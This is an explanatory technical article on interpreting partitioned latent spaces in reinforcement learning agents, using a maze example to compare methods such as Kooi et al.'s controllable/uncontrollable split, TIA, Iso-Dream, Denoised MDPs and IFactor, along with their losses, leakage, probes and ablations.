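# Interpretability of partitioned latent spaces in reinforcement learning

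## What a latent space is and what it means to read one

A reinforcement learning agent that works from camera images or game screens takes in thousands of numbers at every moment. A neural network compresses them into a short list, called the latent vector, and the agent's next action depends on that list. Someone checking the agent would like to read the list directly, for example by finding the agent's position in one number and the layout of the room in another. This usually fails with an ordinary agent because the numbers have no fixed meaning. In a partitioned latent space, designers divide the list into fixed parts and label each part with the kind of information it is meant to hold, but it is hard to know how far to trust those labels.

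### An agent, some walls and a key

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives the state of its environment, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

The running example is a small maze from *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* by Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022). The state is a 48 by 48 pixel picture. The agent starts in the bottom left, a key lies in the top right, and each attempt, or episode, has a random wall layout, one of more than 25 million. The four actions move the agent six pixels up, down, left or right, unless a wall is in the way. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, except the step that reaches the key, which gives 1. The episode ends when the agent finds the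 key or after 50 steps. Shorter routes therefore give a higher total reward. An agent that needs 20 steps collects 1 − 19 × 0.1 = −0.9, and one that never reaches the key collects −5.

Designers usually give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and call the sum of these discounted rewards the return. For each action, a Q-network estimates the return if the agent takes that action now and acts well from then on. In the maze, the network outputs four estimates, and the policy picks the action with the largest. During training, the agent also takes a random action some of the time so that it finds routes it would otherwise miss.

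The agent's experience goes into a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. Each entry holds the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. In deep Q-learning the buffer typically keeps the last million transitions, and training draws small random batches from it, as *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out. For each transition, training computes a target, which in its simplest form is

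r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action a′. It then adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to that target. An older copy of the network supplies the values on the right.

A picture of 48 by 48 pixels is a list of 2,304 numbers, and most of them don't help in choosing a direction. The encoder is the network that turns this picture into the latent vector z, which may have only a handful of entries. The latent space is the set of all such vectors. The Q-network takes only z as input. A "feature" here means one latent number, or a small group of them that someone proposes to read together.

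Some agents also contain a world model, a network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Given the current z and the action "right", it should predict the z for one step further right, or an unchanged z if a wall blocks the move. An agent with a good world model can predict the results of a sequence of moves before making any of them. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, reserves the term "world model" for systems whose latent state summarises more than the current observation, changes over time in a way that helps to predict the future, and reflects the effects of actions. This definition excludes networks that only compress single images.

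### Why the numbers come out mixed

If only the Q-network's error shapes the encoder, the encoder just has to produce a z from which the Q-network can compute good action values. It doesn't have to use one number for the agent's column and another for the walls. Kooi and colleagues observe that latent states can then represent the information "in any arbitrary way", and a little algebra shows how much freedom this leaves.

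Suppose an encoder keeps position and walls in separate numbers, and we multiply its output z by any invertible matrix M, so that z′ = Mz. The first layer of the Q-network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. If we replace W with WM⁻¹, the layer computes WM⁻¹Mz = Wz, as before. All four action values stay the same, and so does the training error. Reward alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the original encoder to one that mixes position and walls together.

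Let p be the agent's column and w a code for the wall layout. One encoder outputs (p, w), and another outputs (p + w, p − w). The second encoder outputs (5, 1) for column 3 and layout 2, and (5, −1) for column 2 and layout 3. A person who watches only the first number sees 5 both times and can't tell that the agent is in a different place in a different maze. The Q-network still has all the information, because half the sum of the two numbers is p and half their difference is w.

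The latent vector may not encode the column at all, because what it keeps depends on what its training required. The Q-network has to produce four action values, so an encoder could in principle output just those four and drop the rest. Two squares in quite different mazes would then get the same latent vector whenever their four action values were the same. Kim makes the general point that a compact state sufficient for control can leave out details needed to reconstruct the image, while a state that predicts future observations well can lack distinctions that matter for choosing an action.

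In a partitioned latent space, the designer decides in advance which entries of z form the controllable part and which form the uncontrollable part. Kooi and colleagues define controllable features as those that actions predominantly affect, and uncontrollable features as those that actions affect marginally or not at all. In the maze, the agent's position belongs in the controllable part and the walls in the uncontrollable part. Assigning the entries doesn't determine what they encode, so each part also needs a training signal that favours the right kind of content. Where the training works, it rules out the encoder with p + w and p − w, because that encoder puts wall information in both parts. Two numbers that hold the position in the controllable part may still come out flipped or rotated.

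If the controllable part has two entries, a person can plot them as a point for each square the agent can stand on, and the points may resemble a floor plan. Kooi and colleagues published plots like this.

The key does not move when the agent acts, so it belongs with the walls. But it always lies in the same area of this maze, and an encoder need not record something that never varies. To study whether and how the encoder represents the key, an auditor also needs mazes in which the key lies somewhere else. The rest of this discussion assumes that such mazes are available.

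### What "interpretable" can mean

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a trained maze agent is heading for the key. The controllable part of the latent space seems to show where the agent is, and a few numbers in the uncontrollable part, which we will call the key feature, seem to show where the key is. People would readily call such an agent interpretable, a word that covers several claims requiring different evidence.

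A feature is **readable** if a person can name what it shows. The auditor wants to see the answer at a glance in a picture, and wants a colleague to reach the same answer from it. Here the auditor would draw the agent as a dot and the key as a cross, watch the dot approach the cross, and answer yes. If the cross sat inside a wall, or the dot jumped across the maze in a single step, the auditor would know that something had gone wrong in the encoder or in their reading of it.

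**Clean.** A feature is clean if it holds the information in its label and little else. The clearest account of the difference comes from work on concept bottleneck models, which are networks with one latent component for each of a set of concepts that people have named beforehand. Training makes each component predict its own concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that this ensures only that the component encodes all of the concept. It does not ensure that the component encodes only the concept. In the worst case one component could contain the entire input and still pass. Their condition for "only" is

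I(Z; X | C) = 0,

where Z is the component, X the input, C the concept and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Once someone knows the concept, in other words, the component should reveal nothing more about the input. For the maze agent, someone who already knows where the key lies should get no help from the key feature in guessing the walls.

Leakage is information that a part contains but its label does not cover. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates leakage about other concepts from leakage about the task. If the position numbers encoded the wall layout, that would be leakage about another concept. They would leak information about the task if they revealed more about the action values than the position itself does. There is reason to expect both kinds because, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based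 Models* (2025) explains, models often learn to encode extra information about the input in their concepts to raise accuracy on the task. The more they encode, the harder it is for a human overseer to follow how the model reaches its output.

The auditor wants some assurance that the key feature is clean, so that a cross in the upper right means a key in the upper right and does not shift with the walls. The usual way to check is with a probe, a small model trained to predict a known variable from latent values. The auditor can train one probe to predict the key's location from the key feature and another to predict the walls from the same values. If the feature is clean, the first should succeed and the second should fail. The second result is weaker evidence, because low accuracy can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it, as Barez, Wu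 and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks.

A feature is **causally understood** if the agent's behaviour depends on it in the way its name implies. Testing this requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the environment or to a latent value, made to see what changes downstream. The auditor might move the key to the top left of the picture, or leave the picture alone and overwrite the key feature with the values for "top left". If the agent relies on the feature as labelled, its route should bend to the left.

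Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such questions on a ladder from the theory of causation. The lowest rung covers association (do A and B go together?), the next covers intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest covers counterfactuals about a single case (on this input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Plots and probes provide evidence only of association. The question "Is it heading for the key?" belongs on a higher rung and requires evidence about causes, because an agent heading for the key would go elsewhere if the key were elsewhere.

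### How a correct label can mislead

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an interpretation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reasons. An interpretation can have either property without the other. The paper's example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. The worst explanation in that situation may be one that is plausible but unfaithful. The stakes in a maze are lower, but a maze is small enough to show exactly where a reader of the latent space goes wrong.

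A first example is an agent whose position numbers, when plotted, form a perfect floor plan. In one maze, column 3 comes out as 3.00. In a second maze with different walls, every column's number is 0.04 higher, so column 3 comes out as 3.04. A plot of either maze looks flawless, and an auditor would be right to label the numbers "position". But the feature is readable without being clean, because the hundredths also encode the walls, and the Q-network may well use that information.

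The trouble gets worse when the auditor intervenes. Suppose they overwrite 3.04 with 5.00 to see what the agent would do in column 5. That edit also replaces the second maze's wall code with the first's, so if the agent turns round, the auditor cannot tell which change caused it. According to Almudévar and colleagues, one of the main drawbacks of leakage is that changing a component may alter other information along with the concept.

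A clean feature can mislead too. Suppose the designers train an encoder on mazes with the key in many different places, and the key feature comes out readable and clean. They then freeze the encoder and train a Q-network on top of it, using only mazes with the key in the top right. The Q-network may learn to steer the agent up and to the right around any walls, and give the key feature no weight. In every one of those mazes, the dot approaches the cross. The auditor correctly identifies the cross on the plot as the key and concludes that the agent is heading for it. If someone then moves the key to the top left, the cross moves with it, but the agent still walks to the top right.

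No probe would have caught this, because the key's location is in the latent vector and a probe would find it there with high accuracy. Barez and colleagues warn that a representation can hold information that later computation never uses. Their scheme for evaluating interpretability methods treats human interpretability and causal validity as separate dimensions, each with its own tests.

Latent numbers can also affect behaviour without being readable. Every move the agent makes may depend on the scrambled numbers p + w and p − w, although nobody could name either of them from a plot. And a feature can affect behaviour even if its name is wrong. If the auditor overwrites the key feature with "top left" and the agent stops instead of turning left, the feature matters to the policy, but "where the key is" does not describe how the policy uses it.

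If the agent's route bends to the left, as the auditor hoped, the result supports only the claim that changing this feature changes the agent's behaviour under the conditions tested, by the standard of Joshi and colleagues. It does not show that the feature is the only thing guiding the agent to the key, or that the agent would respond the same way in a maze unlike the ones the auditor tried.

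## Choosing which information to keep apart

Before training a partitioned latent space, the designer must decide what each part will hold. Kooi and colleagues separated the features that the agent's actions affect from those they don't. Other researchers have divided latent spaces by relevance to the reward, by both criteria together, by individual variable, or by object. Each division makes only some questions about the agent easier to answer.

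### What each division lets an inspector ask

Splitting the latent space into controllable and uncontrollable parts helps identify what the agent can change. If clouds drifted across the background of the maze, the uncontrollable part would encode them along with the walls and the key, without marking the clouds as less important.

Dividing the latent space by reward helps show what the task depends on. The agent, the walls and the key now share one part, and the clouds go into the other. The inspector can see what training has treated as noise, but needs another method to find which of the task-relevant variables the agent's actions change.

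Dividing information by both controllability and relevance to reward gives four groups. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and relevant. The weather is relevant, but the person can't control it. A bird is controllable in the sense that opening the curtain scares it away, but it is irrelevant to the sunlight. A distant plane is neither controllable nor relevant. Using both criteria separates side effects such as the bird, which control alone would group with the curtain and reward alone would group with the plane.

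A designer can also ask for one latent number per variable that the agent can change independently. This idea goes back to *Independently Controllable Features* (2017) and *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017). Both train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few features and rebuilds the picture from them, together with one policy for each feature. Policy k should change feature k and leave the others alone. Selectivity measures how well it does so:

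sel(k) = E[ |f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σ_j |f_j(s′) − f_j(s)| ]

Here f_k is feature k, s and s′ are successive states under policy k, and the sum runs over all features. Selectivity reaches 1 when only feature k changes. The overview *State Representation Learning for Control* (2018) states explicitly that the designer needs to know the number of features in advance.

Suppose two features hold the agent's column c and row r. "Go right" changes only c and "go up" changes only r, so each feature can have a selectivity of 1. If the features hold c + r and c − r instead, every step changes both by the same amount, and neither can have a selectivity above 1/2. High selectivity therefore rules out this kind of rotation, which an ordinary controllable part allows. It does not help with the walls, because no policy can change them. More recent methods use the related observation that a single action usually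 changes only a few variables.

Another option is to give each object a slot, a block of numbers for its position, colour and other properties. The inspector can then look up one object without searching the whole vector. But a slot mixes properties the agent can change with others it can't. A fact about two objects, such as whether they are about to collide, also depends on both slots.

### Eight variables sorted by hand

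The four groups are easiest to judge in a concrete scene, so we add a few things to the maze. A ball rolls back and forth along a corridor, and touching it reduces the agent's reward by 1. One square holds a flower bed, which the agent tramples if it walks across. An arrow on the agent shows the direction of its last move. Clouds drift behind the maze, and a corner of the picture shows a recording of another maze.

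| Variable | Can actions change it? | Does reward, now or later, depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | Yes | Yes |
| Direction of the arrow | Yes | No |
| Flower bed, intact or trampled | Yes | No |
| Wall layout | No | Yes |
| Key's location | No | Yes |
| Ball's position | No | Yes |
| Clouds | No | No |
| Recording in the corner | No | No |

The words "now or later" are needed because some information affects only later rewards. An ordinary step gives −0.1 whatever the layout of the walls, so a network that predicts only the current reward from the positions of the agent and the key doesn't need the walls as input. But the walls determine how soon the agent can reach the key. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with a simulated human body. The movement of the centre of mass is enough to predict a reward for moving forward,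 but choosing the best action may require the full pose.

### From two parts to four

Fu and colleagues divided the latent state by relevance to reward. Their method, TIA, builds on Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences predicted by that model. TIA trains two world models side by side. The task model must support reward prediction. A small network learns to predict the reward from the distractor model's latent state, while the distractor model is trained to make that prediction fail. Each model also produces an image, and a learned mask blends the two pixel by pixel to reconstruct the observation. A distractor model that encoded nothing could meet these objectives, so TIA also trains it to reconstruct the whole observation alone. The policy receives only the task model's state.

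Fu and colleagues found that the distractor state predicted the reward about as poorly as always guessing the average. This is evidence that reward information stayed out of the distractor part, but it does not show whether background information entered the task part. They also report that the distractor model sometimes takes over the reconstruction and deprives the task model of information the policy needs, a particular risk early in training, when rewards are rare. On their project page, Wang and colleagues show a case in which TIA classified the robot's position as noise and the background as signal, so anyone relying on those labels would have studied the background instead of the robot.

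In *Iso-Dream*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2022) instead separated what the agent can control from what it can't. One branch of their world model receives the action, and another predicts its next state without it. A third, static branch encodes the fixed background from the first few frames. To draw controllable information into the action branch, they train a small network to predict the action taken between two successive states of that branch. The designer then chooses what the policy receives. If the uncontrollable changes are just noise, the policy receives only the controllable state. For a task like driving, it also receives predictions of the uncontrollable state several steps ahead, so that it can respond to where other cars are going.

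Wang and colleagues combined the two criteria in the same year. They split the latent state into three parts, here called x, y and n. The next x depends on the current x and the action, while the next y depends only on the current y. The third part, n, may depend on everything but influences only itself. The reward is the sum of a term computed from x and a term computed from y, and the policy receives only x. These constraints don't determine the partition, because x could hold the entire observation and still satisfy them. Training therefore also penalises I(x; s | a), the information that x carries about the observations s once the actions a are known, which favours the smallest x that works.

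Wang and colleagues left n out of their main experiments because the full version took longer to train and sometimes performed worse. The version they mostly tested therefore removes uncontrollable information but has no separate place for controllable things that don't affect the reward, so the flower bed in the extended maze would stay in x.

*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives each of the four groups its own part of the latent state. Its method, IFactor, defines the groups by a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A variable is controllable if an arrow leads to it directly from the last action, and reward-relevant if a chain of arrows leads from it to the reward, at this step or a later one. Only the networks that predict the controllable groups receive the action. The relevant groups depend only on the previous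 relevant state and, for the controllable one, the action, while the irrelevant groups may depend on the whole previous state. Additional training terms raise the mutual information between the relevant groups and future reward, and lower it for the irrelevant groups. Similar terms raise the mutual information between the controllable groups and the action, and lower it for the uncontrollable groups. The policy receives both relevant groups.

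Liu and colleagues also prove that the four groups are identifiable as blocks. Under the theorem's assumptions, each learned group is a one-to-one function of the true group with the same label, but the numbers within a group can still be mixed together in any way that keeps the function one-to-one. In the maze, this would keep wall information out of the group that holds the agent's position, but that group could hold c + r and c − r instead of c and r.

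The assumptions are fairly demanding. The picture and the total future reward must together determine every latent variable, including the random influences on the reward. This relation must be smooth and vary enough from state to state, so it cannot be linear. Variables may affect each other only from one step to the next. A maze in which the ball can roll out of sight behind a wall may break the first requirement.

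Liu and colleagues tested the result on artificial data made to satisfy the assumptions, with two latent variables in each group. They used R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and near 0 for none, to measure how well the true and learned groups predicted each other. Matching groups scored at least 0.97 in both directions, while the method of Wang and colleagues averaged 0.34 and 0.37.

The next experiment used pictures of a cart balancing a pole, with a green light and a second cart as distractors. Matching groups scored between 0.74 and 0.93. In one direction of the test, the group for the cart's position also scored 0.53 against the pole's angle, and the group for the pole's angle scored 0.55 against the cart's position. This may not be leakage, because the cart and the pole may move together, but the scores aren't enough to confirm that the two groups are separate.

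Work from 2026 keeps these divisions and mostly changes how networks learn them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, still give the policy only a task-relevant part. They train that part to stay the same when the look of an image changes, and also to help predict the next state, because features such as the agent's shadow can survive the visual change without being useful for control. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, keep all four groups but compute them from the output of a frozen, pretrained image encoder. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the split between relevant and spurious information to reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and takes its definition of identifiability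 from Liu and colleagues.

### Does a policy need what the agent cannot control?

Wang and colleagues hold that optimal control needs only information that is both controllable and reward-relevant. This is true in the curtain example, where opening the curtain is the best plan in any weather. Liu and colleagues object that a driver has to respond to other cars and the weather, which the driver can't control.

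The two positions are closer than they look, because Wang and colleagues attach conditions and say themselves that a sailor should not ignore the wind. Uncontrollable information is safe to drop if it evolves on its own, does not influence the controllable part, and enters the reward only as a separate added term. The return is then the discounted sum of rewards from the controllable part, x, plus the discounted sum of rewards from the uncontrollable part, y. The agent cannot change the second sum, so the same policy is best with or without it.

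The rolling ball shows how quickly the conditions fail. Suppose first that the agent loses 1 whenever the ball reaches the end of its corridor, wherever the agent is. The loss is a matter of luck, and the policy can ignore the ball. Now return to the original rule, under which the agent loses 1 if it and the ball are on the same square. For two squares A and B, an additive reward would need a function f of the agent's square and a function g of the ball's square such that

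f(A) + g(A) = −1 and f(B) + g(B) = −1,
f(A) + g(B) = 0 and f(B) + g(A) = 0.

The first line adds up to −2 and the second to 0, although both contain the same four terms. So no such functions exist, and the ball can't go into y.

A correct fit of the structure proposed by Wang and colleagues would have to put the ball in x. The policy would then have the information it needs to avoid a collision, so the objection that the method discards information about the ball would not apply. However, someone inspecting x would find an uncontrollable ball in the part meant for controllable things. The walls would be there too, because they affect where the agent can move. In practice, the penalty on x might push the ball out, leaving the policy unable to dodge it. IFactor has a group for uncontrollable but relevant variables, and the ball could stay in that group even if it began to chase the agent, because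 the group may depend on the agent's previous position.

For someone inspecting the latent space, IFactor's arrangement is therefore better whenever things outside the agent's control can interfere with its task. The experiments are less decisive than this argument. Liu and colleagues trained new policies on different combinations of groups in RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk. The policy that received both relevant groups did best, and leaving out the uncontrollable one reduced performance. Overall, IFactor scored about the same on RoboDesk as the method of Wang and colleagues. It did better on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks that involve moving simulated bodies. When a two-jointed arm had to reach for a target with a video playing behind it, IFactor scored 963 and the method of Wang and colleagues scored 544, averaged over three runs.

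But in that video test, the only "uncontrollable but relevant" information that Liu and colleagues list is about the agent's own body, such as positions that follow from its earlier speed, so the gain can't come from anticipating an obstacle. Pan and colleagues test something closer to the case in dispute, a driving simulator that contains other vehicles. They report better results than earlier methods, but those methods differ from Iso-Dream in more than this one choice. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), a later comparison, describes the method of Wang and colleagues as more variable and only moderately successful with distractions, which doesn't settle the point either.

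### Where the groups blur

When an agent drives a taxi around a grid, its actions don't move a waiting passenger, but a passenger who is aboard moves with the taxi. A fixed partition has to give the passenger's position one label for both situations. If that label is based on whether actions affect the position most of the time, it will depend on the training data, because an agent that drives at random seldom picks anyone up, while a trained one carries a passenger much of the time.

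Whether a feature is independently controllable depends on the coordinates the designer chooses, so independent controllability doesn't settle which information to keep apart. While the passenger is aboard the taxi, each move changes the taxi's position and the passenger's position equally, so the selectivity of the passenger's position is at most 1/2. A designer could instead describe the same scene with one variable for where the passenger was waiting and another for whether they are aboard. The second variable is controllable on its own.

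Training data may also fail to show that something is controllable. Under IFactor's definition, a locked door is controllable because an action opens it when the agent holds the key. But if the agent never found the key during training, the door behaves exactly like a wall in the data. Fu and colleagues point to a milder version in robotics, where a network trained to infer actions from successive states readily captures the robot's arm but easily misses the object that the arm pushes.

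Delayed effects also cause trouble, because Liu and colleagues count only effects within one step as control. In their cart example, a push moves the cart at once and tilts the pole a step later, so the cart's position counts as controllable but the pole's angle does not, even though the task is to control the pole. If pressing a switch in the maze opened a gate ten steps later, the switch would likewise count as controllable and the gate would not. Wang and colleagues could not put the gate in y, because the gate doesn't evolve independently of the agent. Reading "uncontrollable" as "beyond the agent's influence" would therefore be right for y, if the fit is good, but wrong for IFactor's uncontrollable group.

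### What a part labelled irrelevant can hide

All these methods define relevance by the reward that the designers wrote down. The maze reward doesn't depend on the flower bed, so the flower bed's state belongs in a part of the latent space that the policy never receives. If the relevant part contains no information about the flowers, the agent's route can't depend on whether they are in the way. This causal conclusion follows from the architecture, without any intervention. It also means that the agent will trample the flowers whenever the shortest route crosses them.

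An inspector who plots only the relevant variables will see an efficient walk to the key and miss the damage, which shows up among the controllable but irrelevant variables. Someone looking for side effects should start with those. IFactor keeps them in a separate group, whereas TIA would mix the flower bed with the clouds and the recording. Even a separate group may hold less detail. In the Control Suite experiments, Liu and colleagues gave each irrelevant group half as many numbers as each relevant one.

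The "irrelevant" group can even include the goal of the task. In the RoboDesk test, the robot must press a button that turns a television screen green, and part of its reward depends on how green the screen is. Wang and colleagues list the green hue as controllable and reward-relevant, but IFactor learned to put it in the controllable but irrelevant group. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that the hue adds no information about the reward once the arm and the button are known. That may be good enough for choosing actions. But if the button broke, the arm and the button could look normal while the screen stayed the wrong colour, and the inspector would have to look in the "irrelevant" group to find out.

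## Training a controllable and an uncontrollable part

Kooi and colleagues train the two parts with several losses, error scores used to adjust the networks. Two losses push the parts towards different kinds of content. A third prevents the encoder from giving every picture the same latent vector, and a fourth removes uncontrollable information from the controllable part.

Training the two parts doesn't require a reward. For the random maze, an agent taking random actions fills the replay buffer with 50,000 transitions from about 1,000 mazes. Training then runs for 50,000 updates, each on a batch of 32 transitions. The controllable part, zᶜ, has two numbers, and the uncontrollable part, zᵘ, is a 6 by 6 grid of numbers. Kooi and colleagues chose these sizes based on what they knew about the environment.

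### Two predictions of the next state

The encoder turns the current picture s into (zᶜ, zᵘ) and the next picture s′ into (zᶜ′, zᵘ′). A network T_c takes the current latent vector and the action a, and predicts how zᶜ will change. Its loss is the squared error

L_c = ‖ zᶜ + T_c(zᶜ, zᵘ, a) − zᶜ′ ‖².

T_c needs zᵘ as an input because "right" moves the agent only if there is no wall on its right. A second network, T_u, predicts the change in zᵘ without the action:

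L_u = ‖ zᵘ + T_u(zᵘ) − zᵘ′ ‖².

Both networks are residual predictors, meaning they predict a change and add it to the current value. For walls that don't move, T_u only has to output zero.

L_u penalizes the encoder for storing the agent's position in zᵘ. Suppose zᵘ contained a copy of the position in which each step moves the point by 0.3. The four actions are equally likely, so the best guess without knowing the action is that the agent stays where it is, and every unblocked step adds a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09. The penalty is proportional to the square of the copy's size, so a copy ten times smaller adds only 0.0009 per step, and L_u does little to remove it.

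L_u also depends on the random actions to keep the agent's position out of zᵘ. If the buffer came from an agent that always walked right, T_u could predict its position quite well without the action.

Training updates the encoder with gradients passed back from each loss, which measure how the loss would change if a latent number changed slightly. Since zᵘ is an input to T_c, gradients from L_c would normally reach zᵘ and train the encoder to store information there that helps predict the agent's next position. Kooi and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, which lets T_c receive the values in zᵘ but blocks L_c's gradients from passing back through them. In their experiments they also blocked the gradient through the current zᶜ, which let them train T_c at a higher learning rate without instability. With both gradients blocked, L_c shapes the encoder only through its target, zᶜ′.

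### Why a constant encoder scores so well

If the encoder outputs the same latent vector for every picture, the next latent vector always equals the current one, so T_c and T_u can output zero and L_c and L_u are both exactly 0. This failure is called representation collapse. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) demonstrates it in a simple world with one movable dot, where an encoder trained only on forward prediction mapped every position of the dot to essentially the same point.

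Kooi and colleagues avoid collapse with a contrastive loss, an idea that they took from an earlier maze agent. It compares each latent vector z with the latent vector z̄ of another picture in the batch:

L_H = exp(−C_d · ‖z − z̄‖).

Here ‖z − z̄‖ is the distance between the two vectors, and C_d is a constant that the designer sets. Kooi and colleagues used 13 for the random maze, 15 for a simpler environment with four fixed mazes, and 5 for a game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. With C_d = 13, two identical vectors give a loss of exp(0) = 1. Vectors 0.1 apart give exp(−1.3), or about 0.27, and vectors 0.3 apart give exp(−3.9), or about 0.02. A constant encoder therefore gives 0 on both forward losses but 1 on the contrastive loss, its maximum.

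Here is one update in numbers, with a single number for the walls to keep it short. The agent moves right, and the encoder gives

- before the move, zᶜ = (−0.20, 0.40) and zᵘ = 0.70;
- after the move, zᶜ′ = (0.10, 0.40) and zᵘ′ = 0.70.

T_c predicts a change of (0.25, 0), which would give (0.05, 0.40). This is off by 0.05, so L_c = 0.0025. T_u predicts a change of 0.01 where there was none, so L_u = 0.0001. If the comparison picture lies 0.3 away, the contrastive loss L_H is about 0.0202 and the three losses add up to 0.0228. At a distance of 0.1, the total would be about 0.275, nearly all of it from L_H. The constant encoder's total is 1, so even rather poor predictions give a lower total loss than collapse.

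Of these three losses, only the contrastive one trains the encoder to put the walls in zᵘ. L_u is 0 if zᵘ never changes, and the stop-gradient prevents L_c from training the encoder to include wall information. Walls end up in zᵘ because they differ from maze to maze, which helps to separate pictures, and because T_u can predict them without the action.

The random maze needs a second contrastive term. Two pictures drawn from a buffer of about 1,000 mazes almost always show different walls, so zᵘ alone can keep them apart while zᶜ collapses to a single point. With four mazes, about a quarter of the pairs show the same walls, and the encoder has to use the agent's position to separate them. This probably explains why Kooi and colleagues ran into the problem only when they moved to a very large number of mazes. Their remedy applies the same formula to zᶜ alone and gives each term a weight of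 one half:

L_H = 0.5 · exp(−C_d · ‖z − z̄‖) + 0.5 · exp(−C_d · ‖zᶜ − z̄ᶜ‖).

### How walls get into the controllable part

L_u discourages controllable information in zᵘ, but L_c doesn't discourage uncontrollable information in zᶜ. Suppose zᶜ has a spare third number that encodes the wall layout. The layout stays the same throughout an episode, so T_c can always correctly predict a change of zero for that number, which then adds nothing to L_c. In the ball game, the same holds for a spare number that encodes the ball's height, as long as the ball falls predictably. Receiving the action as input neither helps nor hurts T_c's predictions of the walls or the ball.

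The contrastive loss makes leakage worse. Its second term keeps zᶜ from collapsing by penalizing latent vectors that are close together, so it also rewards encoding any information that varies between pictures. For example, if the agent is on the same square in two mazes and zᶜ holds only its position, the two values of zᶜ are identical and the second term is at its maximum of 1. Shifting one of them by 0.1 according to the walls reduces the term to 0.27.

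Kooi and colleagues found this kind of leakage in the ball game. The paddle moves only left and right, so one number is enough for it. When they gave zᶜ two numbers, some information about the ball turned up there. To remove it, they added an adversary: a network T_adv that tries to predict zᵘ from zᶜ, with the loss

L_adv = ‖ T_adv(zᶜ) − zᵘ ‖².

The adversary and the encoder train on this loss in opposite directions. T_adv changes so as to lower the error, while a reversed gradient changes the encoder so as to raise it. The encoder's full objective is

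L_enc = L_c + L_u + L_H − L_adv,

with no extra weights on the terms. If T_adv guesses 0.20 in the worked example, where zᵘ is 0.70, L_adv is 0.25 and the encoder's total falls by that amount. A constant encoder gains nothing from this term, because the adversary soon learns to predict a constant exactly.

With the adversary, the ball's position had a negligible effect on zᶜ, even though the second number was still available. In the random maze, the agent's position takes up both numbers of zᶜ, and the results with and without the adversary were extremely close. A designer who knows how many numbers the controllable variables need can make zᶜ exactly that size, leaving no room for anything else. For a robot or a complicated game, the designer usually doesn't know how many are needed, so a zᶜ that is safely large enough will have spare numbers, and the adversary becomes necessary to keep other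 information out of them.

Kooi and colleagues argue that the adversary rules out even nonlinear relations between the two parts, and suggest that it roughly minimises their mutual information. This is too strong in general, because the adversary is a small network with a particular loss. It can miss at least three kinds of leakage:

- **Fine detail.** In the earlier example of a flawless floor plan, the hundredths of each position number encoded the walls. To use them, the adversary would have to give very different answers for 3.00 and 3.04, and a small network may never learn such a steep function.
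- **Information that leaves the average unchanged.** Suppose zᵘ is −0.8, 0 or 0.8 for three kinds of maze, and the first and last are equally common. A spare number in zᶜ could mark the middle kind. With or without the mark, the best guess for zᵘ under a squared error is 0, so the adversary gains nothing from the leak.
- **Information missing from zᵘ.** The adversary predicts zᵘ, not the environment. If zᶜ records clouds that zᵘ ignores, L_adv doesn't register them.

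Like a failed probe, a high adversary error is therefore only weak evidence that the information is absent.

### What each failure looks like

Kooi and colleagues ran ablations, in which they changed or removed parts of the method and plotted the results. These tests are useful to anyone training a partition because several of the failures look quite different from one another. All the ablations except the reconstruction test used the random maze.

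| Change | What happens to the latent space |
|---|---|
| C_d too high | The points stay in a compact cluster |
| C_d too low | The points spread out needlessly, and zᶜ takes on shapes that keep them far apart |
| No stop-gradient on zᵘ | Predictions of the agent's moves get slightly better, but zᵘ becomes harder to read |
| No residual prediction | zᵘ loses almost all its readable structure |
| Only the contrastive term on the whole of z | zᶜ collapses |
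| Only the contrastive term on zᶜ | zᵘ no longer shows clear differences |
| Pixel reconstruction instead of the contrastive loss (four mazes) | Similar-looking pictures bunch together, and the predictors do little more than copy their input |
| Encoder's learning rate too low | zᶜ collapses |
| Encoder's learning rate too high | zᵘ becomes distorted |
| Learning rate of T_c too high | zᶜ loses its structure |
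| Learning rate of T_c too low | zᶜ keeps its structure, but T_c predicts moves poorly |

C_d had the most influence of all the settings, and both very high and very low values fail. The force that pushes two points apart is the slope of the loss, C_d · exp(−C_d · d) at distance d. With C_d = 13, this is about 3.5 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.26 at 0.3, so close neighbours separate and then repel each other only weakly. With C_d = 60, the force is already down to 0.15 at a distance of 0.1, which is too weak to expand the cluster much further. With C_d = 2, it is still 0.27 at a distance of 1. The final layer of the encoder keeps each number in zᶜ between −1 and 1, so points that still repel each other at that distance tend to crowd towards the edges, which warps the floor plan.

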